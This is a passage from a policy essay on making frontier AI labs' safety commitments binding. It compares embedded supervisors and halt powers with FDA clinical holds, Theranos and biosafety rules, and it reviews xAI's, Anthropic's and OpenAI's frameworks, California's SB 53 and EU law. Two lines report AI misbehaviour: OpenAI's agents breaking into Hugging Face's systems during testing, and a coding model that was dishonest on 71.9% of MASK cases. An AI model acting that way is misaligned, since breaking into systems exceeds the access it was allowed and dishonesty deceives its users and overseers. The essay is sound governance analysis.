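Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Rosenbacke and colleagues welcome this but argue that the evaluators still couldn't stop anything. They propose putting a team of supervisors inside each frontier lab, modelled on those who work inside banks. Participating labs would pay into a common fund, so no lab would pay its own supervisors directly.

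If the team had a concern, it would go first to a named senior manager, then to the lab's board, then to an independent outside body, with a time limit at each stage. One person on the team would have the power to halt three kinds of action:

- starting a training run above a stated amount of computing power
- releasing a model above a stated level of capability
- letting AI agents operate outside a sandbox, a closed environment for testing.

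The person with the power to halt the lab would not report to its chief executive, and the lab could not dismiss them. A contract would set out what evidence a stop required, how long it could last and how the lab could appeal.

The proposal is vague about what the outside body would do. Rosenbacke and colleagues want it to decide whether to extend emergency stops, which would require a good understanding of the models. Yet the body they outline has five to seven members who judge labs' published answers about who holds control, do not inspect models and have no power to stop anything. Someone would have to give this body both jobs or create a second one. Three of the four authors disclose that they also work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they may benefit if labs adopt such ideas.

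The power to halt a lab helps only if regulators use it. Switzerland's bank regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and took many smaller steps, but the bank still collapsed in 2023. Supervisors of AI labs would face similar pressure to wait, especially if they hoped to work at one later.

A controlling founder has some reasons to sign. The stops would take effect only after a set number of labs had joined, so he would not have to slow down alone. Musk has publicly agreed that the industry is moving too fast, and the contract would restrain his rivals as well as him. It could also restrain whoever inherits his shares.

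I still doubt that Musk would sign the contract. He has made himself irremovable at SpaceX and is unlikely to let an outsider block his next model. Liang would probably also need Beijing's approval to admit foreign supervisors. Anthropic and OpenAI are more likely to join, because their chief executives already answer to other people. One founder could block the contract if every major lab had to sign before it took effect. If only two or three had to sign, it might bind the labs that already have some checks and leave out the founder-controlled ones.

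If Musk signed the contract and then released a model that the supervisor had halted, xAI's guards could immediately keep the supervisor out of the building. SpaceX's directors and other shareholders could do little about it. The independent body or the other labs would have to go to court, which they could do only if they were parties to the contract. They would struggle to win damages before the model had hurt anyone, because they could not show what loss the breach had caused them. They would do better to ask a judge to order xAI to withdraw the model.

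This kind of order can work even against Musk. In July 2022 he tried to back out of buying Twitter for $44 billion. Twitter sued within days under a clause that let it ask a court to force the purchase, and he completed it in October, before trial. But Twitter had billions of dollars at stake and excellent lawyers, while a small supervisory body might have neither. The dispute also took more than three months. A judge can grant a temporary order faster, but perhaps not fast enough to stop a release that Musk decides to make the same day.

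Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a lab could withdraw from the contract, restructure or move its work abroad. They therefore want cloud companies, insurers, investors and customers to deal only with supervised labs. That could make leaving expensive for Anthropic, but much less so for a founder with his own money and data centres. They conclude that governments will need laws with licences and penalties for labs that refuse to cooperate. Even with such laws, a court could make xAI switch off a model on its own servers, but could not recall one whose weights Musk had already published.

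## How biotechnology halts privately funded work

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people in the United States needs the government's permission first, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can stop the trial at any time. No AI lab faces a comparable rule before it trains or releases a model. The FDA's power is the same whether the drug belongs to millions of shareholders or to one person. But some American rules on dangerous biology depend on who funds the work, and a founder rich enough to fund it privately can avoid most of those.

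### Four checks on a drug trial

A trial's sponsor is the company or person responsible for it. Every sponsor faces the checks in this table, except that many trials have no data monitoring committee.

| Check | Who appoints it | What it sees | What it can stop | Does the sponsor's ownership matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA review before the first patient | The government | Animal results, manufacturing details, the trial plan | The start of the trial | No |
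| Ethics board | A hospital, a university or a firm that sells reviews | The trial plan, consent forms, reports of unexpected harm | The trial at the sites it oversees | Not in law, but the sponsor may choose and pay the firm |
| Data monitoring committee | Usually the sponsor | Results so far, including who received the drug | Nothing; it advises the sponsor | Yes, because the sponsor decides |
| Clinical hold | The government | Whatever the sponsor must file, and what inspectors find | A planned or running trial | No |

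The sponsor of a drug trial files an application with the FDA and then waits 30 days. If the FDA raises no objection in that time, the trial may begin, so officials cannot block it by failing to respond. The eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* sets out these rules, which make no exception for a founder who pays for everything himself.

Musk has faced a similar check at Neuralink, which he co-founded and helped to finance. The company makes brain implants, and the FDA must also approve the first human trials of such devices. Reuters reported that the FDA rejected Neuralink's application in early 2022, partly because of the implant's lithium battery and the chance that its wires would move inside the brain. Musk could pay engineers to fix these problems, but Neuralink could not begin a human trial until the FDA approved one in May 2023. The first patient received an implant the following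 January.

An ethics board, or institutional review board, must also approve the trial plan before any patient joins. It has at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It reviews the trial at least once a year and can suspend it. A hospital's managers can block a trial that the board has approved, but they cannot override its refusal. At OpenAI, by contrast, the chief executive can overrule the internal group that reviews a model's safety.

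Sponsors can often choose a commercial ethics board, which has a reason to keep its customers happy. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office tested three of these boards with a fake company and a risky study plan for a surgical gel that did not exist. Two rejected the plan, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it unanimously. Coast closed soon afterwards. An ethics board hired by an AI lab would have the same reason to please the lab.

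A trial's data monitoring committee reviews the results while the trial is running. In many trials neither doctors nor patients know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo, so they may not notice that the drug is killing people. The committee can compare deaths in the two groups. In December 2006 the committee for torcetrapib, a heart drug that Pfizer was testing on about 15,000 people, found 82 deaths among those taking it and 51 in the comparison group. It recommended stopping the trial, and Pfizer did so within a day, although it had spent about $800 million on the drug.

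Pfizer could have rejected the advice but would have gained little. The FDA was unlikely to approve a drug with those results, and every further death would have strengthened the case against Pfizer in court. The committee's advice worked because the evidence was clear and others could punish the company for ignoring it.

### When the FDA can order a hold

The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* defines a clinical hold as an order to delay a planned trial or suspend a running one. Other messages from officials to a sponsor about a trial's defects are "solely advisory", according to the text around *Clinical holds and requests for modification* (2010) in the Code of Federal Regulations. Once a hold begins, no new patients may join, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

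For an early trial, the FDA can order a hold on any of these grounds:

- The trial exposes people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury.
- The doctors running it are not qualified.
- The sponsor's briefing document for those doctors is misleading, wrong or materially incomplete.
- The application contains too little information to judge the risks.
- The trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes patients only because they could have children.

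The FDA can also stop a later trial if its design is clearly too poor to answer the question it is meant to answer.

Officials can therefore put a drug trial on hold because information is missing, without proving that the drug is dangerous. Most of the authorities pursuing xAI over Grok's images need proof of a breach. A founder can delay those authorities by keeping his test results secret, but the same secrecy would prevent a drug trial from starting.

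The rules also restrict the FDA. Unless patients face an immediate and serious risk, officials must try to settle the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, and the FDA has found that this resolves most potential holds. It can order a hold by telephone but must explain it in writing within 30 days. Once the sponsor has answered every objection, the FDA has 30 days to reply. If it misses that deadline, the hold continues, because the trial can resume only after officials say it can.

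If a doctor running a trial has broken the rules, the FDA can also put that doctor's other trials on hold. According to FDA guidance, this is because ordinary penalties may come too slowly to protect the patients. In the worst cases, eCFR's *Termination* allows officials to cancel the sponsor's application, which ends every trial under it.

### Theranos

Theranos sold blood tests to patients without passing most of these checks. Elizabeth Holmes founded the company in 2003, at 19, and claimed that its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood. The machine could do only a few, and Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' equipment.

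Elizabeth Holmes owned about half of Theranos's stock, and her shares carried 100 votes each, according to Knowledge at Wharton. Those figures imply that she held about 99% of the votes. Waikar (2018) reports a talk by John Carreyrou, the Wall Street Journal reporter who exposed the company, about an earlier attempt to replace her, when her position was less secure. After two employees told the directors that she was exaggerating revenue forecasts, the board decided that the company needed a more experienced leader, but Holmes talked the directors out of it.

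The Theranos board had a real chance to remove Elizabeth Holmes in 2008 and did not take it. She did not yet have her supervoting shares, which she received between 2013 and 2015, according to the complaint that the securities regulator, the SEC (2018), later filed against her. Afterwards the board could give advice but had no say over who was chief executive, according to *While Theranos’ Board Can Give Advice*, California Healthline's digest of press coverage.

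Elizabeth Holmes's majority of the votes did not prevent Theranos's directors from asking for the test data, but they asked few questions. The board included two former secretaries of state and a retired admiral, but few people who knew anything about blood testing. One of the former secretaries, George Shultz, testified in 2017 about the allegation that Theranos was secretly using ordinary machines: "I didn't probe into it. It didn't occur to me" (BioSpace, *Theranos Directors Admit Not Questioning Elizabeth Holmes as Allegations Arose*). Axios (2017) reported that by March 2017, some 17 months after the Wall Street Journal's first article, the company had not commissioned an outside investigation. Founder control may have made the directors more passive, because directors who cannot act on a bad answer have less reason to ask.

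Former staff and outsiders stopped the testing instead. Tyler Shultz, George's grandson and a former Theranos employee, became one of Carreyrou's sources. Erika Cheung, a former laboratory employee, complained in September 2015 to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that licenses medical laboratories. Inspectors arrived that month, and the Journal published its first article in October. By then, under pressure from the FDA, Theranos had stopped using its miniature blood container for all but one test.

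The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) told Theranos on 25 January 2016 that its Californian laboratory was putting patients in "immediate jeopardy". The company replied but did not enclose the exhibits it cited. On 18 March CMS (2016) proposed to revoke the laboratory's certificate and fine the company $10,000 a day. Revocation would bar the laboratory's owners from owning or running any laboratory for at least two years. According to Theranos, CMS imposed sanctions in July. One of these, a limit on blood-cell tests, took effect on 15 July, according to G2 Intelligence's *Democratic Committee Leaders and CMS Present Latest Challenges to Theranos*.

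Theranos appealed the revocation, which could delay it. But the company closed its laboratories and public testing centres in October 2016, about 13 months after Cheung's complaint. The following April it settled with CMS, which withdrew the revocation and cut the fine to $30,000. Fortune (2017) reported that in return the company agreed to stay out of blood testing for at least two years. By then it had voided or corrected more than 830,000 results, about 11% of all it had issued, according to *Theranos Agrees to Two Year Ban* (Brennan, 2017).

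CMS could stop the testing but could not take away Holmes's votes. She kept them until March 2018, when she settled the SEC's claim that she had helped defraud investors of more than $700 million. According to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018), she agreed to convert her supervoting shares into ordinary ones, return 18.9 million shares, pay $500,000 and accept a ten-year ban on running a public company. She neither admitted nor denied the claims.

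The criminal law also did more for investors than for patients. The Justice Department's *Criminal Cover Sheet* (2018) dates the case against Holmes and the company's former president, Ramesh Balwani, to 14 June 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges about patients. Another jury convicted Balwani on both sets of charges. Holmes received a sentence of about 11 years, and *Elizabeth Holmes reportedly approved to move to halfway house next year* (Faheid, 2026) reports that she is expected to move to a halfway house in August 2027.

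A drug company making similar claims would have had to show the FDA its evidence before treating anyone. Theranos avoided this requirement because the FDA had long chosen not to require approval for tests that a laboratory designs and runs itself. The FDA tried to close this gap in 2024, but a federal court struck down its rule in March 2025. A rule requiring proof first would have made it harder to sell patients tests using false claims, even if, as Carreyrou suspected, no law would catch someone intent on lying.

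### Privately funded pathogen research

Some biological research is dangerous before it reaches a patient. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and a small part of it makes viruses or bacteria more harmful or more contagious. Scientists do this to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic, while critics fear that an accident could start one. The FDA has no authority over an experiment that involves no patients and no product.

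For years the government controlled this work mainly through conditions on its grants. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier federal policies did not cover research without federal funding. In 2022 a team at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the coronavirus. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice in one experiment, compared with 100% for the early strain. Federal health officials said the university should have consulted them. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that its safety committee and the city's health commission had approved them.

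President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), was supposed to close the gap. It gave officials 180 days, until the start of November 2025, to develop and carry out a strategy for research without federal money. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (U.S. government, 2026) came out in July 2026 and still leaves privately funded work to a working group. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all of the dangerous research would take a new statute.

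As of late 2026, the main restrictions still depend on federal funding. Federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function research, and an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years. A university that accepts such funding must also identify privately funded experiments of this kind and report them once a year, but the policy does not forbid them. Institutions that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to set up equivalent oversight. If they refuse, they may find it harder to get federal money later, but this would matter little to a founder who never planned to apply for it.

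The new system is unfinished even for federally funded work. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to create their review committees. The policy also generally excludes purely computational work, such as building an AI model that designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

Private laboratories must register with the government before they handle certain listed pathogens, such as the Ebola virus, and they need approval for some experiments on those pathogens. They are also subject to export controls. But a private laboratory could make an unlisted virus more contagious without asking any federal official for permission.

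### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

Rules that cover privately funded work can still fail to stop someone who hides it. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who had founded a gene-sequencing company, announced in November 2018 that he had helped create the first gene-edited babies. He had altered a gene in the embryos of twin girls, hoping to make them resistant to HIV. A third child was born later. Chinese guidelines already prohibited using such embryos to start a pregnancy.

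Investigators in Guangdong province found that He Jiankui had raised money himself, organised the project privately to avoid supervision and used a forged ethics approval. Documents obtained by the news site STAT suggested that public grants may also have contributed. His university had put him on unpaid leave and said it knew nothing about the work. Several American scientists knew of his plans and some urged him to stop, but none raised the alarm publicly before the gene-edited twins were born.

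He Jiankui's university dismissed him in January 2019. That December, a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally. Two colleagues received shorter sentences. China has since made it a specific crime to implant a gene-edited human embryo. The punishment may deter others, but the girls born from the embryos he edited will carry the edits all their lives and could pass them on.

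Since 2015, Congress has barred the FDA from considering applications for trials that would use edited embryos to start a pregnancy. The ban applies regardless of who funds the trial, but only in the United States. In November 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive, a start-up whose backers include Sam Altman, had looked at places where embryo editing is legal, including the United Arab Emirates. Its chief executive denied that the company was rushing to edit embryos for pregnancy and said it would first have to establish whether the technique was safe.

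### What AI regulators could borrow

Governments could require permission before a model reaches the public, as the FDA does before a drug reaches a patient. The US Commerce Department did not act on Fable 5 until three days after its release. Under a rule like the FDA's, Anthropic would have filed its test results a month earlier, and officials could have objected before anyone depended on the model. The rule would apply equally to xAI, and officials could refuse its application solely because it lacked enough evidence to judge the risks.

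The two-year ban in laboratory law would also be useful because it applies to owners personally. A regulator that cannot dismiss a founder could still forbid him to run another lab. Requiring the regulator to meet deadlines and give written reasons would protect founders, especially those who had quarrelled with the government.

Other parts of the system fit AI badly. A drug trial gives a known substance at a known dose to a limited number of consenting people. A frontier model has millions of users whose purposes nobody listed in advance, and it can harm people who have never used it. Pfizer's committee could compare 82 deaths in one group of the trial with 51 in the other, but if a model helps one user in ten million to build a weapon, a test on thousands of users will probably miss it.

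The FDA also has experience that a new AI regulator would lack. Congress gave it much of its power over drug trials in 1962, after thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe. Drug companies rarely defy the FDA, partly because they will later need its approval to sell the drug. A founder who uses a model only inside his own company needs no such approval.

Models can also do damage before release, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during testing. A rule that applied only to release would not cover this, just as the FDA has no authority over a virus that never leaves the laboratory. An AI regulator would need power over training and internal use as well, whoever pays for them.

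## What makes a safety commitment binding

A safety commitment binds an AI lab only if someone other than the lab's leaders can enforce it and the leaders cannot cancel it on their own. AI labs wrote most of the safety rules they follow and can usually rewrite them, unlike a drug company, which cannot rewrite the FDA's rules when a trial goes badly.

The table ranks six kinds of commitment from easiest to hardest for an ordinary company to escape.

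| Commitment | Who can enforce it | Who can change it | What a breach usually costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Nobody, unless it misleads customers or investors | Whoever made it | Embarrassment |
| Published safety framework | Nobody, unless a statute requires the lab to follow it | The lab | Embarrassment, or a fine under such a statute |
| Contract | The other parties | All the parties together | Damages or a court order |
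| Corporate charter | Shareholders and directors | Usually the board and a majority of the votes | A shareholder lawsuit |
| Agreement with a public authority | The authority | The lab and the authority together | A court order |
| Statute | Officials, and sometimes private citizens | The legislature | Fines, court orders, occasionally prison |

xAI's *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* (February 2025) promised an updated version within three months. The update took six months, and nobody outside the company could enforce the deadline.

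When one founder controls a lab, a contract is often a stronger safety commitment than a charter. A charter is normally harder to escape, because changing it takes both the board and the shareholders. But at SpaceX, Musk chooses most of the board and outvotes the other shareholders, so the charter restrains him very little. He cannot change a contract without the other party's consent, and Twitter held him to his agreement to buy the company. The difficulty is finding another party that cares about safety and can afford to enforce the contract in court.

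A charter is weakest in a company with one owner. Benefit corporation laws generally let only shareholders and directors enforce the company's public purpose. In Delaware, shareholders can sue over that purpose only if they together own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. If a founder owns every share, he is the only shareholder who could sue, and he would be suing over his own decisions. The directors could object, but he can replace them. People harmed by a model may have claims for their injuries, but they cannot enforce the charter.

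A charity's donors are not much better placed. Musk brought three claims on behalf of OpenAI's nonprofit, seeking to recover money for the charity. The judge dismissed them because Musk had no standing to sue in the charity's name, according to OpenAI's court brief (2026). Four of his original 26 claims remained just before the trial, which he lost.

### xAI's benefit-corporation status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a public benefit corporation (Peterson, *Musk's xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With 'Positive Impact' Goal*). According to The Decoder, Nevada law required the company to have an outsider assess its effect on society every year and to publish a report.

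xAI gave up this status in May 2024. It made no announcement, and the change came to light a year later in Nevada's corporate records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* relates. In the meantime xAI's own lawyers went on claiming it. xAI's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed jointly with Musk on 22 May 2025, calls the company a public benefit corporation and accuses OpenAI of betraying its charitable mission. The lawyers had carried most of the text over from an earlier version of the complaint, which may explain the mistake, but they had written that version after May 2024 too. OpenAI's lawyers seem not to have noticed either. In counterclaims filed in April 2025, OpenAI (2025) described xAI in the same way.

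xAI had outside investors in 2024, and no investor is known to have gone to court over the change. Today even that possibility has gone, because xAI belongs to SpaceX. If Musk restored the old status tomorrow, the shareholder entitled to enforce it would be SpaceX, which he controls. SpaceX's own investors would first have to gather the 3% of its shares that they need to bring a suit on its behalf.

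### xAI's three safety frameworks

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (2025), dated 20 August, set two numerical limits for releasing a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. It also had to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise appears to believe.

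Six days later xAI published test results for a new coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) does not mention the 50% limit. It attributes the result partly to safety training that taught the model to answer any request without clear harmful intent, and argues that the score is not a serious concern because few people would use a coding model as a general assistant. It also acknowledges that people could use the model for general chat.

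AI Lab Watch, a group that tracks labs' safety practices, pointed out the breach, and The Information reported it at the end of September. Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the group, accused xAI of violating its policy and trying to do it quietly. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of the August document, calls the 50% limit "comically bad" because a model could lie almost half the time and still pass.

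xAI could have defended the release under the framework's clause about benefits outweighing risks. But if xAI could set the limit aside whenever it judged the benefits to be greater, the limit was never much of a commitment.

| | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions answered | Fewer than 1 in 20 | Fewer than 1 in 20 | No number |
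| Dishonesty on MASK | Less than 1 in 2 | Less than 1 in 2 | No number |
| Named tests of dangerous knowledge or skills | Four | Four | None |
| Benefits may outweigh a bad test result | Yes | Yes | No such clause |
| Harmful manipulation as a separate danger | No | No | Yes |

xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025) came out on 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect. It kept both limits and declared that it complied with the new law, which makes a large lab's failure to follow its own framework punishable. From 1 January 2026, a release like that of Grok Code Fast 1 could have exposed xAI to a fine, provided the law covered the model.

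The limits lasted another six months. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026), in force since 30 June, refers to thresholds, risk tiers and safety margins but gives no numbers for them. It is stricter in some ways, since it applies to developing a model as well as releasing it, commits xAI to a full risk assessment at least once a year, and drops the clause about benefits. xAI may have given European regulators a fuller version in private, since the EU code of practice it cites lets labs publish only a summary.

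Outsiders still have a harder time showing that xAI has broken a promise. In 2025 anyone could compare 71.9 with 50 and see that it had. Under the June framework, xAI itself determines whether the risks are acceptable, so a critic would have to show that it had not really made that determination.

### Pledges to pause at other labs

Labs with more complicated ownership have also retreated from their promises. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed in 2023 that developers publish the conditions under which they would stop. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve companies with such policies. Several of the early policies contained something close to a promise to pause.

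The best-known safety commitment was in Anthropic's original 2023 policy, which required it to pause training if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026 with version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*. TIME reported that Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its executives argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace. The current text, version 3.4, also allows Anthropic to argue that its models add little risk beyond what competitors' models already pose.

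OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, barred the company from continuing to develop a model whose risk after safeguards was "critical", the top level. Under the current version, from April 2025, OpenAI can develop and release a model at that level with strong enough safeguards, as it did with Astra. It may also relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable protection, but it must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

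In 2024, Google DeepMind committed to pausing development or deployment, or taking other precautions, if a model approached a danger threshold before the safeguards were ready. In 2025, it recast some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, reasoning that they would protect society only if other labs adopted them too. Its current framework relies on an internal body to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

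In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any model that reached the highest danger level if the company could not reduce the risk. But a model counted as dangerous only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, because Meta wanted to measure what the model added to tools people already had. A Meta model might therefore not count as dangerous if a competitor's model was equally dangerous. Under the framework that replaced it in April 2026, the decision depends on officials' review of the remaining risk and the Chief AI Officer's approval.

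These explanations all rely on competition, and the argument has some merit, since a lab that stops alone loses money and influence and may barely slow the technology. But every lab knew it had competitors when it made the original promise, and a pledge to pause is only useful when a lab has strong reasons not to pause. A founder who controls a lab can keep or abandon such a pledge more easily than most lab leaders can.

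A weaker pledge doesn't always lead to worse conduct. Anthropic delayed its next training run nine months after dropping its promise to pause, and OpenAI held up training on its most capable models in August 2026. Neither company would have broken a promise by continuing to train.

### OpenAI's agreement with California

In October 2025 OpenAI made promises that it cannot withdraw on its own. It needed to restructure its for-profit business, and the assets at stake belonged partly to a charity. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charitable assets in the state and could have sued to block the plan. He agreed not to object in exchange for the terms in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (California Attorney General, 2025).

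The agreement commits OpenAI to keeping the safety committee's power to halt releases. OpenAI must warn the attorney general before making any material change to that power. It must also give him 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to any of the following:

- a change in who controls the company
- a change to the company's mission
- a reduction in the Foundation's power to appoint directors
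- a move of either headquarters out of California.

He can hire experts to examine these plans at the Foundation's expense. Senior executives must be available to meet with his office every quarter.

If OpenAI broke the agreement, the attorney general could sue in San Francisco Superior Court, whose authority both sides have already accepted. The agreement sets no fine, so he would probably ask a judge to order OpenAI to comply. The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, so it would stay in force even if Altman persuaded every director and shareholder to abandon it.

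Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar terms. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. One of her conditions gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who did not sit on the company's board. It had only one until Paul Christiano joined its board about a month before the deadline. OpenAI might have appointed him anyway, but the timing suggests that the condition had some effect.

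CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that critics thought the agreement was full of holes. The agreement's text supports them on several points. The attorney general cannot order a halt himself, and the committee that can is not obliged to. He gets 21 days' notice of the most important changes but cannot veto them, so he would have to find a legal argument against them in that time. The Foundation keeps control only while it holds a special class of shares, which its directors may give up. Members of the public cannot enforce any of the agreement if a future attorney general loses interest.

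It is still the strongest commitment that any large American lab has made about a specific power to halt, but it depended on leverage that officials lack over most founders. xAI, Meta and DeepSeek were never charities, so Musk, Zuckerberg and Liang have never needed an attorney general's consent to restructure. The nearest equivalent would be a settlement in which Virginia, Oregon or California ended its case over Grok's images in exchange for safety terms that a court could enforce.

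### California's SB 53

SB 53 makes a large lab's published framework legally binding. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started training, such a model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

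| Duty | Frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a safety framework and follow it | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments | No | Yes |
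| Send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use | No | Yes |
| Pay up to $1 million for each violation | No | Yes |

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The act also protects certain whistleblowers, who can bring their own cases if a lab retaliates.

SB 53 prescribes very little of what a framework must contain. A lab has to describe how it sets thresholds, reviews safeguards and uses outside testers, but it chooses the thresholds itself and need not promise to pause. It can weaken the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A promise is therefore enforceable only while it remains in the framework. This gives a lab a legal reason to remove any numerical target it might miss, though that may not be why xAI removed its two.

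Vague wording can also help a lab defend itself when it is accused of breaking a commitment. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. Fortune (2026) reported the allegation that the release broke SB 53. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work on their own for long periods. The Midas Project could not ask a judge to decide which reading was right.

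Legislators weakened the act before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, lists the concessions to the bill's opponents. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. SpaceX raised more than 85,000 times the maximum penalty when it went public. The act also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, which could matter to SpaceX because it does so much government work.

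### A lab below the thresholds

Suppose a founder sells a software company for $10 billion and puts $1 billion a year into a new San Francisco lab that sells nothing. The lab uses 6 × 10^25 operations to train a model that is as good at finding software flaws as any on the market.

SB 53 imposes no duties on this lab because its model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, too few to count as a frontier model. The lab would be a frontier developer only if it had started training a larger one. The founder could release the current model without a framework or a risk assessment, and the act would not require him to report a disaster it caused. Other laws, including those on negligence and fraud, would still apply, but mostly after the harm had occurred.

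Now suppose the lab improves the model with another 5 × 10^25 operations. That brings the total to 1.1 × 10^26, which makes the lab a frontier developer. It must publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date and intended uses, and report critical incidents. But its revenue is zero, because money from its founder is not revenue, so it needs no framework and the act's fines do not apply to it.

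The result changes again if the founder kept his software company and it has revenue of $600 million. The act counts businesses under common control as affiliates, so the lab is a large frontier developer and has every duty in the table. A founder who still owns a big business therefore faces more regulation than one who sold his, even if their labs' models are identical. California used revenue to spare small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of a lab funded by one person's fortune.

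Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions the worry that companies might deliberately stay just below SB 53's threshold of 10^26 operations, but they may fall below it without trying. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year had used fewer operations than this, including some that advanced the frontier. SB 53 requires developers to publish risk assessments only for models above the threshold, so it would not have covered those releases. Anthropic published assessments anyway, but a founder who preferred secrecy would not have to. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from January 2027, but these would take effect only if the legislature adopted them.

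### Other laws

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and closely follows California's law, but sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. Like California's law, it was softened before it was enacted. The bill legislators passed in June 2025 set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and the governor negotiated these down to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's SB 315 has whistleblower rules similar to California's. None of the three laws lets officials shut down a model.

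The European Union's AI Act applies more widely. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and it sets no minimum revenue for developers. The imaginary founder's first model would be well over that threshold. If he offered it in Europe, even for free, he would have to assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The act would generally not apply if he kept the model for research inside the lab.

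Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a lab with no revenue can be fined. More importantly, the Commission can order a developer to restrict a model, withdraw it from the European market or recall it. xAI signed the safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025 and Meta refused to sign any of it, but the act binds both. A founder could avoid the act by leaving the European market, but he would lose his customers there.

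No US federal statute requires a lab to publish or follow a safety framework. President Trump has instead tried to limit state AI laws. His December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department team to challenge them in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, however, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court or Congress overrides it.

A founder with enough money can also challenge a law in court. xAI sued California over a separate act that requires developers to post a general summary of their training data, arguing that the act violates the company's freedom of speech. A district court refused to suspend the act while the case continued. xAI's appeal was before the Ninth Circuit in July, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). A victory for xAI could make it easier to challenge SB 53, which also works mainly by requiring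 labs to publish information.

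## What happens when the money stops

None of these laws makes a founder keep paying for a lab. He may stop because he has run out of money, has changed his mind, or wants to win an argument. If he is running out, people who see the lab's accounts can usually tell months ahead. A change of mind can come without warning, even when he is richer than ever. If he wants to win an argument, threatening to stop paying may be enough.

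Threats to withdraw funding matter mostly where a founder pays for a lab he doesn't control. Musk doesn't need to threaten xAI's managers, because he can dismiss them.

### How long the money lasts

A lab's runway is the time it can keep going on the money it has:

runway = money available / (spending − income)

For a lab with no income, dividing the money available by daily spending gives the number of days the money will last. SpaceX reportedly spent $7.7 billion on AI capital projects, such as data centres, in the first quarter of 2026. That is about $86 million a day, so $1 billion would last about 12 days. The table applies the same rate to other sums. The figure for DeepSeek's autumn round comes from Crunchbase, a database of start-up funding, via the research firm Sacra.

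| Sum | Amount | Runway at SpaceX's rate |
|---|---|---|
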